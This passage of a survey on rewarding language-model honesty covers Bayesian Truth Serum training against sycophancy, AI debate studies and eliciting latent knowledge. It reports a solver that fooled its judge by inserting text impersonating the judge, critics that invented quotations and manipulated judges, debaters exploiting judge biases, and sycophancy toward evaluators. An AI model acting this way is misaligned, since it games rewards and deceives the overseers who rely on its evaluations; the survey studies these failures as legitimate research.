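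Qiu and colleagues' expert sees earlier answers from the source and the target, so the method can use this kind of knowledge. But three example questions are probably too few to reveal a political habit, and their tests used questions with recorded answers, not political disputes. The larger reward depends only on the agreement being unexpected, so two models that had learned from the same flawed study would also receive 1.03.

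## Does rewarding surprisingly common answers correct errors or only sycophancy?

Agreement can be better evidence when nobody expected it. Dražen Prelec of MIT built a payment rule, the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), on this idea. Respondents predict one another's answers, and an answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. Researchers have since used BTS as a training reward for language models. It reduced sycophancy in some small models without labels, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to correct mistakes that a model makes regardless of who is asking.

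### An answer and a prediction

Under the rule Prelec published in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each possible answer. The score is the sum of two parts:

information score = ln(share who gave this answer ÷ average share predicted for it)

prediction score = sum over all answers of [actual share × ln(predicted share ÷ actual share)]

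The information score averages predictions using a geometric mean, which for two predictions is the square root of their product. The prediction score is the logarithmic score described earlier, shifted so that a perfect prediction scores 0 and any other scores below 0.

Suppose ten people answer a true-or-false question. Six say "true", four say "false", and all ten predict that 75% will say "true".

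| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 75% | ln(0.6 / 0.75) = −0.223 | −0.054 | −0.277 |
| False | 40% | 25% | ln(0.4 / 0.25) = 0.470 | −0.054 | 0.416 |

"False" earns more even though fewer people chose it, because its share of the answers was larger than the group predicted. Everyone made the same prediction, so they all get the same prediction score. When the answer and prediction scores are weighted equally, the ten totals always add up to zero, apart from rounding.

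People do best by answering honestly because their own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. In the restaurant example, a diner who had a good meal expects 85% of other diners to be satisfied, and one who had a bad meal expects 60%. The diner who had a bad meal therefore expects 60% of the others to report "good". She also expects their predictions for "good" to average about 75%, because the satisfied 60% will predict 85% and the rest will predict 60%. Since she expects "bad" to be more common than predicted, she does best by reporting "bad". The diner who had a good meal expects 85% of reports to be "good" and the predictions to average about 81%, so he does best by reporting "good".

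Miller and colleagues' earlier method worked only if the website already knew the 85% and 60% figures. BTS uses the respondents' predictions instead. The respondents must still share a common prior, and the guarantee holds for large groups. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) found a case with three respondents in which honesty was not the best strategy.

### When the surprising answer is also the true one

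Prelec designed BTS for opinions, where one can ask only for honesty. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two reports to find the correct answer. Its rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, probably because they know it as a large, historic city. They expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore higher than the actual share, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

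Prelec and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the real world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would say yes in a world where it was. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, which makes "no" more common than predicted. If respondents reason this way, the rule always selects the answer best supported by their combined evidence.

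Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking for their predictions of how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two-thirds of respondents say yes with a confidence of 2/3 and the rest say no with a confidence of 5/6. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions, however, differ between the two questions.

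Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art price questions are the most relevant to systematic error. Respondents knew that expensive works are rare, so they leaned towards low prices, and a majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%, because people had predicted few such votes.

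A crowd can therefore correct a bias that most of its members share, if some members know more and the crowd's predictions of the vote reflect that bias. The rule helped less where these conditions were weaker, reducing errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On most general-knowledge questions, respondents predicted a vote between 40% and 60%, so the rule had few opportunities to overturn a majority.

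Prelec and colleagues say the rule can handle claims nobody can verify, including what would have happened under a different public policy, so it could in principle apply to California's wage rise. They add that respondents with misleading evidence may settle on a wrong answer. If most economists had relied on one study and nobody knew it was flawed, the surprisingly popular answer could be wrong too.

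Inaccurate predictions can also make the rule fail. If 3% of people say the Earth is flat and the average prediction is 1%, "flat" is the surprisingly popular answer. On a political question, supporters of an answer might deliberately predict too few votes for it to make it look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with BTS payments, which penalise inaccurate predictions.

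Most of this work has been done with people. According to MIT's laboratory page *Bayesian Truth Serum*, projects have applied the method to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. In an early test on language models, Goel (2023) found that surprisingly likely responses were more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw false answers. That test concerned which responses to trust, and it is weak evidence about current models or the effects of training on surprise.

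### Sixty-four answers from one model

Mytsyk and colleagues did train on it, to reduce sycophancy. They used 1,000 true-or-false questions, drafted with ChatGPT and then checked by the researchers. Half had the answer "true", and each came with a user's opinion. In one, the user says, "I live in Yangon and Yangon is the capital," and asks whether the capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw, which it is. The researchers trained on 800 questions, used 100 to decide when to stop training and kept 100 for testing.

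For each training question, SmolLM3-3B wrote 64 responses, each containing reasoning, an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". A program treated each response as a separate respondent and computed its BTS score. Training then made the responses with above-average scores more likely, without using correct answers or human ratings.

The prompt asked for the percentage "of people on Earth" who would say "true", but the program scored the prediction against the 64 responses. Mytsyk and colleagues use the human percentage as a stand-in for the percentage among the responses because a language model has no natural group of peers to name in a prompt, but they did not check how well this works.

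### What the theorems promise

In their theory, the model's belief about a question is the distribution of answers it would give if nobody influenced it. If the model is 70% inclined towards "true", each response has a 70% chance of having "true" as its private answer. An honest response gives that private answer, and a sycophantic one gives the user's view instead. The assumption of a common prior is doubtful for opposed political camps, but it is easier to defend here because all 64 responses come from the same weights.

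According to the first theorem, a response's expected reward is highest when its prediction honestly reflects how the others will answer, whatever answer the response itself contains. This is exactly true for groups of any size when the two scores are weighted equally.

According to the second theorem, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one if the group is large enough. When all the other responses are honest, an honest answer averages 0 and a sycophantic answer averages less than 0. When some of the others are sycophantic, honest answers average more than 0, and sycophantic answers still score lower than honest ones.

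Rewarding surprisingly common answers corrects sycophancy only if the predictions of how common each answer will be already allow for it. Suppose the model is 20% inclined towards "true", the user favours "true", and half the responses follow the user while the rest follow the model's own inclination. About 60% of the answers will then be "true". If the predicted share is still 20%, "true" earns an information score of ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10 and "false" earns ln(0.4 / 0.8) = −0.69, so the reward favours sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to rise before it fell. Four of their five BTS training runs with different weightings showed an initial rise, though it could be noise.

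The second theorem also holds only on average over many questions, so the reward can still favour sycophancy on a particular one. Suppose every prediction is 50%. If the model's honest answers match the user's view 90% of the time, always repeating that view earns 0.59, while answering honestly earns 0.37 on average. If they match it only 10% of the time, repeating it earns −1.61, while answering honestly still averages 0.37. Sycophancy therefore earns more than honesty on questions where the model already tends to agree with the user, which is where sycophancy does the least harm.

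The third theorem states that if the whole group adopts the same answering rule, no rule earns a higher information score than honesty. Always giving the same answer earns 0. Always swapping "true" and "false" earns as much as honesty, but Mytsyk and colleagues argue that a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up doing this, because every mixture of honesty and swapping earns less.

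These theorems rank rewards but do not prove that training reduces sycophancy. Their main comparison of honest with sycophantic answers applies to very large groups, which 64 responses only approximate.

### What the training achieved

After BTS training, the share of test answers that changed when the researchers added a user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with an opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The test used an ordinary prompt that did not ask for a prediction, so the improvement carried over from the prompt used in training. On this model and these questions, BTS prevented changes about as well as rewarding correct answers directly, which left 5% of answers changing, but it raised accuracy slightly less, by 13 points compared with 17.

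The researchers varied the weights on the two scores to see what each contributed. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers that flip | Accuracy with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores equally | −19.0 | +13 |
| Double weight on prediction | −21.0 | +16 |
| Double weight on information | −14.0 | +12 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
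| Correct answers (uses labels) | −18.0 | +17 |

Training failed without the prediction score. Nothing else keeps the predictions accurate, so without it the standard for what counts as surprising can drift. Under the training prompt, the model gave the same answer to every question, so its flip rate was 0%, but its accuracy was 49%. Under the ordinary prompt, it still answered 95% of questions correctly when users gave no opinion, but only 49% when they did.

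The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score does not depend on which answer a response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two guesses. The training prompt described a reward for surprisingly common answers, which may have discouraged agreement even when the actual reward did not depend on the answer. Or responses that gave the majority answer may also have predicted the majority better, so that rewarding good predictions indirectly rewarded those answers. Until someone tests these explanations, it is unclear how much of the main result comes from rewarding surprisingly common answers.

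The effect also depended heavily on the model. Besides running the true-or-false test, the researchers trained separate versions on five-turn conversations in which the user keeps pushing back, and counted the turns before the model first gave in.

| Model | Answers that flip (points) | Turns held, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −19.0 | +0.79 |
| Phi-3 mini | −9.2 | +1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 | +0.28 |
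| Qwen3 4B | +2.0 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 | +0.62 |

On the true-or-false test, Llama, Qwen and Gemma barely changed. Qwen initially flipped on only 10% of questions, which left less room for improvement. Late in training, Phi-3 began giving the same answer to every question. The researchers chose an earlier version by hand after looking at the correct answers, so that result was not fully label-free.

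The conversation results look better, since all five models held out longer, but unreadable answers counted as giving way. SmolLM3 gave an unreadable answer in 20 of 200 conversations, down from 50, which probably accounts for part of its gain.

### Labels are cheaper, when they exist

Mytsyk and colleagues compared BTS with three methods that train on correct answers. Two of them, synthetic data and tuning selected attention heads, appeared earlier in connection with sycophancy. The third, SMART, searches for good chains of reasoning and trains the model on them.

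| Method | Flips after training | Accuracy with an opinion (points) | Accuracy without one (points) | Computation (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | 4% | +13 | −2 | 9.37 |
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 | +1 | 0.11 |
| Selected attention heads | 3% | +19 | +2 | 0.11 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 | −1 | 1.10, excluding the search |

Synthetic data did best and took roughly one-eightieth of the computation that BTS did, because BTS needs 64 new responses for every question. Tuning selected heads took just as little computation, but under the BTS prompt, which was not used in its training, accuracy fell by 12 points when the prompt included an opinion and 15 when it didn't. BTS and synthetic data worked under both prompts. A developer with trustworthy labels would have little reason to choose BTS, which is more appealing when labels are missing or disputed.

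The researchers also replaced BTS with other peer-prediction rewards. Robust BTS has the stronger guarantee, because honesty is an equilibrium in any group of three or more. It compares each response with only two others, using the prediction from one and the answer from the other. With this reward, flips rose by 11 points. A variant that fixes the group's total reward left flips almost unchanged.

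Peer Truth Serum asks for no predictions and has the weakest guarantee of the group. It reduced flips by 15 points. It rewards a response for matching another one, and the reward is larger when the answer has been rare in the past. If 75% of earlier answers to a question were "true", the reward for a match on "false" is three times the reward for a match on "true", before the method subtracts a constant from every reward.

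The strength of a mechanism's guarantee therefore poorly predicted how well it trained a model. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers reduces sycophancy. They also point out that Robust BTS gives a noisier reward, because it uses two other responses instead of all 64, and that this noise alone might explain its failure.

### What happens to a mistaken belief

When a user's opinion shifts a model's answers away from its belief, BTS can shift them back. The theory describes that belief as whatever training has left in the model, without reference to the correct answer. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the same reward would preserve the error.

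Suppose the answer in 80% of a model's responses is that California's wage rise did not reduce employment, and in the other 20% that it did. The table shows the information score of each answer when all the responses contain the same prediction.

| Predicted share saying "no losses" | Score for "no losses" | Score for "losses" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.29 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.12 | 0.69 |

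Training makes the majority answer more common if the responses underestimate its share, and less common if they overestimate it. Neither outcome depends on whether the wage rise eliminated jobs. The prediction score pushes the predictions towards the actual 80%, where neither answer has an advantage.

If all 64 responses agree, they have the same information score, so only their predictions can make their total scores differ. Mytsyk and colleagues print three responses from a training group in which the user claimed that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia. Asked whether the capital is Ulaanbaatar, all three reasoned that it is and then answered "false". Two predicted that 95% of people would say "true", and the third predicted 50%. If those three were the whole group, each would earn an information score of 2.23 for its wrong answer. The response that predicted 50% would score highest overall,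 so training would make that response and its wrong answer more likely. Once every response also predicts that everyone will give the same answer, all the scores are 0 and training stops changing the model.

In that case the model had learned the right answer, and training on other groups that included honest responses could lead it to give that answer. A model that has learned to treat it as true that the wage rise eliminated no jobs may never produce the other answer.

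The mismatch between the model's responses and its predictions about people could even strengthen a slant for a time. If a model answers "no losses" in 80% of its responses but predicts that 55% of people would agree, that answer is surprisingly common and earns 0.37, while the minority answer earns −0.81. When the model mostly rejects a popular misconception, the same mismatch would help, because the true answer would be more common among its responses than it predicts for the public. The reward favours answers the model gives more often than it predicts people would, and the difference may come from knowledge or bias.

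The experiment offers only weak evidence on this point. When users gave no opinion, accuracy fell from 97% to 95%, so BTS did not correct the model's remaining errors. But the drop was two questions out of 100, which could easily be chance, and there were only three errors to correct. Rewarding correct answers did not raise accuracy either. Under the BTS prompt, where there was slightly more room to improve, accuracy stayed at 92%. The researchers ran each version once, with a single random seed, and every training question came with a user's opinion.

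The questions were about capitals, arithmetic and health advice, and most also had settled answers. A better test would check whether BTS training changes answers that a model gets wrong without any prompting from the user. Mytsyk and colleagues did not set out to test this.

### Why the responses are not a crowd

The surprisingly popular rule can overturn a mistaken majority because the minority may know something the majority doesn't. Somebody in a large panel has learned that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that knowledge affects both their vote and their prediction of how others will vote. But the 64 responses come from the same weights and the same prompt, and differ only through random sampling. A thousand more would measure more precisely what the model tends to say about California, without adding any information about the state itself.

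Randomness can still bring out knowledge that the model uses only occasionally. In one response, the model might recall a study that found job losses, while most of the other responses repeat the usual claim. If 10% of the responses report losses and the average prediction is 5%, that answer scores ln(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.69, and training makes it more common. This looks like the informed minority in the Philadelphia example. But an answer based on a discredited or invented study would get the same score if its actual and predicted frequencies were the same.

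A developer could supply independent information by including different documents in the prompt for each response, with Dube's estimates in some and those of Clemens and colleagues in others. The responses would then differ for reasons related to the evidence. But they would no longer share one prompt, as Mytsyk and colleagues' theory assumes they do, and the result would depend on which documents the developer chose.

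## Does debate between models lead judges closer to the truth on controversial claims?

Peer prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum score answers but not the reasons for them, so a mistake that every model shares can earn full reward. Debate adds a judge, who reads arguments for opposing answers and picks a winner. A model can then earn reward by showing that the usual answer is wrong. In experiments, debate has modestly improved the accuracy of human judges. Researchers have also begun using judges' verdicts to train models, but mostly on questions with known answers.

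### Why an honest debater might win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the winner of this zero-sum game. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the developer can use the model's answers without running debates.

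Suppose two models debate how much California's wage rise reduced fast-food employment. One answers 1.3%, based on a comparison with other areas. The other replies that employment in those areas was already following a different trend before the law, and that matching them to California's earlier trend shrinks the fall to 0.3%. (Both figures are Dube's.) If the first debater insists that the trends were similar, the dispute narrows to whether two lines on a chart moved together before April 2024, which a judge can check without training in economics. But if the first debater attacks the matching method instead, a lay judge may be no better off than before.

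Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. But whether it is true depends on the judge. If judges accept 70% of rebuttals to false claims and 20% of rebuttals to true ones, a debater who opens with the truth wins 80% of the time, and one who opens with a falsehood wins 30%. But judges might accept 60% of rebuttals to a true claim they dislike and only 40% of rebuttals to a false claim they like. The truth would then win 40% of the time and the falsehood 60%, so the same training would teach the model to state the falsehood.

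### COVID-19 claims and two groups of judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had labelled true or false using journal articles. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges held mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half held sceptical ones.

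In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single copy argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time. They analysed 448 sessions of each kind. Judges gave an answer before and after every session.

| Judges' beliefs | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
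|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's best-known result is that final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Half of the 15.2 points arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference for sceptical judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and more than half of it existed before they read any arguments.

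Consultancy did harm because one-sided arguments often persuaded judges. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. An opposing debater seems to protect against this. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

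The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general beliefs had little effect on how well they judged these claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. People can accept this whatever they think of official advice on masks. The study is therefore weaker evidence about whether debate can correct a political lean than its choice of judges suggests.

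Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. They gave GPT-4o personas based on the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. With these personas, it reached 78.5% accuracy after debate when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Human judges reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8%. It is unclear why personas helped. In debates, the persona judges agreed with the people they imitated only 66% of the time, so a developer could not use them as substitutes for those people.

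All these results concern whether debate helps a judge decide. Rahman and colleagues did not train the debaters, so they did not test whether rewarding a model for winning makes its answers more truthful. A judge who is right 70% of the time could still provide a useful reward if the errors were random, but if they fell mostly on claims the judge disliked, they would bias the model, much as biased labels do.

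### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses questions on which a false general belief leads to specific errors. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research rather than an existing market. About half the judges began with the false general belief. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

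Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate was larger than in the COVID-19 study and is better evidence that debate can correct an existing misconception. But the judges finished only about eight points above guessing, and the topics were obscure scientific and technological developments, on which people have less at stake than on politics.

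Debate had mixed effects on model judges' accuracy. When told to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. Some of this resistance may be obedience to the prompt. But even without an assigned belief, debate significantly improved only one of the five commercial models, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The judge's ability may also matter. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

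### Training models on the verdicts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate after the debaters had trained to win, which an earlier attempt had failed to show. That result concerns the judge's decisions, while Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured whether training improves the model's own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.

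The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution and another criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to fool the judge, often by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and that result.

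The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. Even then, it quibbled over wording and used emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues report that a parallel study by Wells and colleagues (2026) also found both higher accuracy and spurious critiques that fooled the judge.

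In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic because users see only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. Debate training can therefore improve answers without making both debaters honest, which is less than Irving and colleagues hoped for.

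This is direct evidence that training on verdicts can make a model's answers more accurate, but it comes only from mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective check, a model judge may be much worse at telling persuasive or sycophantic arguments from sound ones.

### When the judge's bias becomes the reward

Irving and colleagues foresaw that a debater might open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that no reply would change the judge's mind. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined judges' written explanations of their verdicts, including 196 from debates in which one side used an argument designed to exploit a bias. In those debates, judges sided with the debater who used the argument 62% of the time.

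Models can adapt to a judge's views even before a debate starts. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded four models' views on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They then described to each model a judge likely to hold the opposite view and let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. Rewarding them for winning would strengthen this sycophancy towards the judge.

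The same study found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying is harder. But if pretraining has taught a model that minimum wages are harmless, both copies in a debate share that lean, and the copy arguing for it may be more convincing even if the belief is wrong. Unlike peer prediction, debate gives the other copy a reason to look for contrary evidence, but that copy can only use evidence it can find and explain.

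A true claim can also lose to a false rebuttal if the debate ends before the opponent can disprove the rebuttal, or if the judge cannot check it. In the California debate, a debater could falsely say that the government had since revised the job figures. The opponent may need far more than one sentence to disprove this.

### Panels, quotations and cheaper refutation

Irving and colleagues suggest replacing a single judge with a majority vote. Drawing the judges from opposed camps could also keep training from rewarding either camp's bias. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when the truth suits their side and 40% when it doesn't. A judge drawn at random from an evenly mixed pool is right 60% of the time whichever side the truth suits, and a majority of three is right about 65% of the time. If all three came from the camp the truth didn't suit, the majority would be right only about 35%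 of the time. Mixing judges doesn't help when both camps make the same mistake.

In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of groups of human judges, with votes weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question did not improve accuracy further. Among model judges, a group of seven drawn from a mixture of models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while a group of seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate.

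But model judges can share mistakes, as models in peer prediction do. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even panels mixing model families were less accurate than they would have been if their judges' errors were independent.

Quotation checks guard against invented evidence. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on earlier experiments, describes debates about short stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could support their arguments with certified quotations, which gave the judge some text to rely on. A similar check could confirm that Dube's paper reports a fall of 0.3%, but it could not show whether his comparison is fairer than the one by Clemens and colleagues, or whether the debater had left out a less convenient result.

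Newer protocols try to limit the work needed to refute a false argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives the side with the correct answer the higher expected reward even when its computing power is limited. But this protocol requires debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). In shorter debates that examine only one part of the argument, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so difficult that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both know it is there.

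In prover–estimator debate, one model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. The estimator can give low probabilities to a suspicious set of claims without locating the error, and it wins if the prover cannot show that any of those probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation.

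The cost is that some true arguments also lose. The protocol accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of their parts. For example, if a conclusion needs ten independent steps that are each 95% likely, it has a 60% chance of being true. At 90% per step, the chance is only 35%. An estimate of California's job losses that depends on many assumptions could fail this test even if it were correct. (The researchers have since corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

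The protocol has not yet worked well in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models this way on reading-comprehension questions and found that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. They attribute this to a mismatch between the behavior rewarded in theory and the behavior that training can find. The starting model had only one billion weights, though, so larger models might do better.

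Prover–estimator debate also relies on human judgement to settle the smallest claims. People will usually agree on a mathematical step, but in the California debate, the last claim might be that restaurants in other states are a fair comparison. Judges could still decide that based on which result they prefer.

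## Can any reward on answers guarantee honesty?

Scoring rules, peer prediction and debate all reward a model for what it writes. A model can earn that reward by reporting what it believes or by predicting what its evaluator will accept. If the evaluator is right about every training question, both strategies produce the same answers and earn the same reward.

### The camera and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the system must have worked out that someone would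 tamper with the camera. The developers want to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

They therefore train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions about simple cases in which people can be sure what happened. One possible reporter, the direct translator, states the system's own information about the diamond in words. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both answer every training question correctly. If a thief fools the camera after training, the translator reports a theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the simulator scores higher than the translator in training because it reproduces their mistakes.

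Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a joking political example in which someone asks a superintelligent model for an important insight. The model replies that the person's political opponents cause all problems, because that is the answer the person is most likely to believe.

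In that joke the questioner is also the evaluator, so predicting the evaluator is sycophancy. In ordinary training the user and the evaluator are different people. A model that predicts its evaluators gives every user the evaluators' view, so a sycophancy test would not detect this behavior.

### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with an AI weather reporter, which reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about these measurements. No instrument records sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it, although the model may be able to infer it from the temperature and rainfall.

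The measurements are observable variables, and the sunshine is a latent one. ELK concerns variables that are latent for the people asking, and better tools can make some of these observable. Astronomers had only inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846. But no tool will make the effect of California's wage rise on jobs observable.

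If a grader can tell which answers are true, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, because the model's best guess has the highest chance of earning the reward.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest answers are always true if the model has enough information and is capable enough. A model has enough information if each possible set of inputs is compatible with only one answer. It is capable enough if its answers earn close to the highest possible reward even when circumstances change, for example when the wind gauge jams. The football referee described earlier would have enough information if his linesmen were always right, but if he wrongly suspected them of taking bribes, he would honestly make bad calls. The published evidence on California's wage rise does not settle its effect, so even a very capable model could honestly report the wrong effect.

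### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Friedl and colleagues' main theorem is that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof has four steps.

1. Consider two goals a model might acquire in training. One is to give the answer that is most likely to be true, and the other is to give the answer the evaluator will accept.
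2. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training questions. The same answers then achieve both goals, and they earn the full reward.
3. A fully capable model with either goal therefore looks perfect. If the training method has no other basis for choosing between them, it may produce either one.
4. Suppose there is some situation outside training in which the evaluator would be wrong. The model that predicts the evaluator then gives the wrong answer, even though it has an accurate picture of the world.

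The theorem depends on the assumption in step 3, which Friedl and colleagues call indifference. A training method is indifferent if, as far as its developers can tell, it might produce either model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that actual training is equally likely to produce both.

A companion theorem states the problem of slanted labels in its most general form. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will reproduce them.

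### Fact-checkers and disputed claims

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 settled political claims and rewards it for agreeing with a team of fact-checkers. The model could learn to report either what the evidence supports or what the fact-checkers will say. The table shows how often each policy would earn the reward, assuming for simplicity that the evidence always points to the truth.

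| Claims | Fact-checkers' mistakes | Reports the evidence | Predicts the fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | None | 100% | 100% |
| Settled | 2%, at random | 98% | 98% |
| Settled | 2%, in a predictable pattern | 98% | 100% |
| Disputed | 20%, in a predictable pattern | 80% | 100% |

The two policies give different answers only when the fact-checkers are predictably wrong. On the disputed claims, the model that reports the evidence is always right and the other is wrong a fifth of the time. But if the fact-checkers also grade the final test, the honest model will appear worse.

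The theorem covers models that state a single answer, but the same ambiguity remains when models give probabilities, because a proper scoring rule rewards them for predicting the recorded answer.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but a method could still make honesty more likely. The theorem is consistent with a method that produces an honest model 99 times out of 100, and also with one that almost never does. Friedl and colleagues do not estimate how likely either outcome is.

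The theorem also requires the evaluator to be wrong somewhere. If a developer rewards forecasts based on the official count of fast-food jobs, a model that predicts the count differs from one that predicts actual employment only when the count is wrong. Training on outcomes therefore gives a model fewer opportunities for harmful imitation than training on fact-checkers' verdicts.

A developer can also add claims where later evidence corrected the fact-checkers' verdicts. A model that predicts the original verdicts then loses reward on those claims. It could still learn to predict the corrected verdicts, but those are wrong less often. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about AI assistants that help people understand more of what happens in the vault. People could then label harder cases, but the reporter might learn to simulate these better-informed people.

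The real problem may be harder than the one the theorem covers, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If a model's representation of an economy has nothing corresponding to "the effect of the wage rise", it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

### Evidence from inside the model

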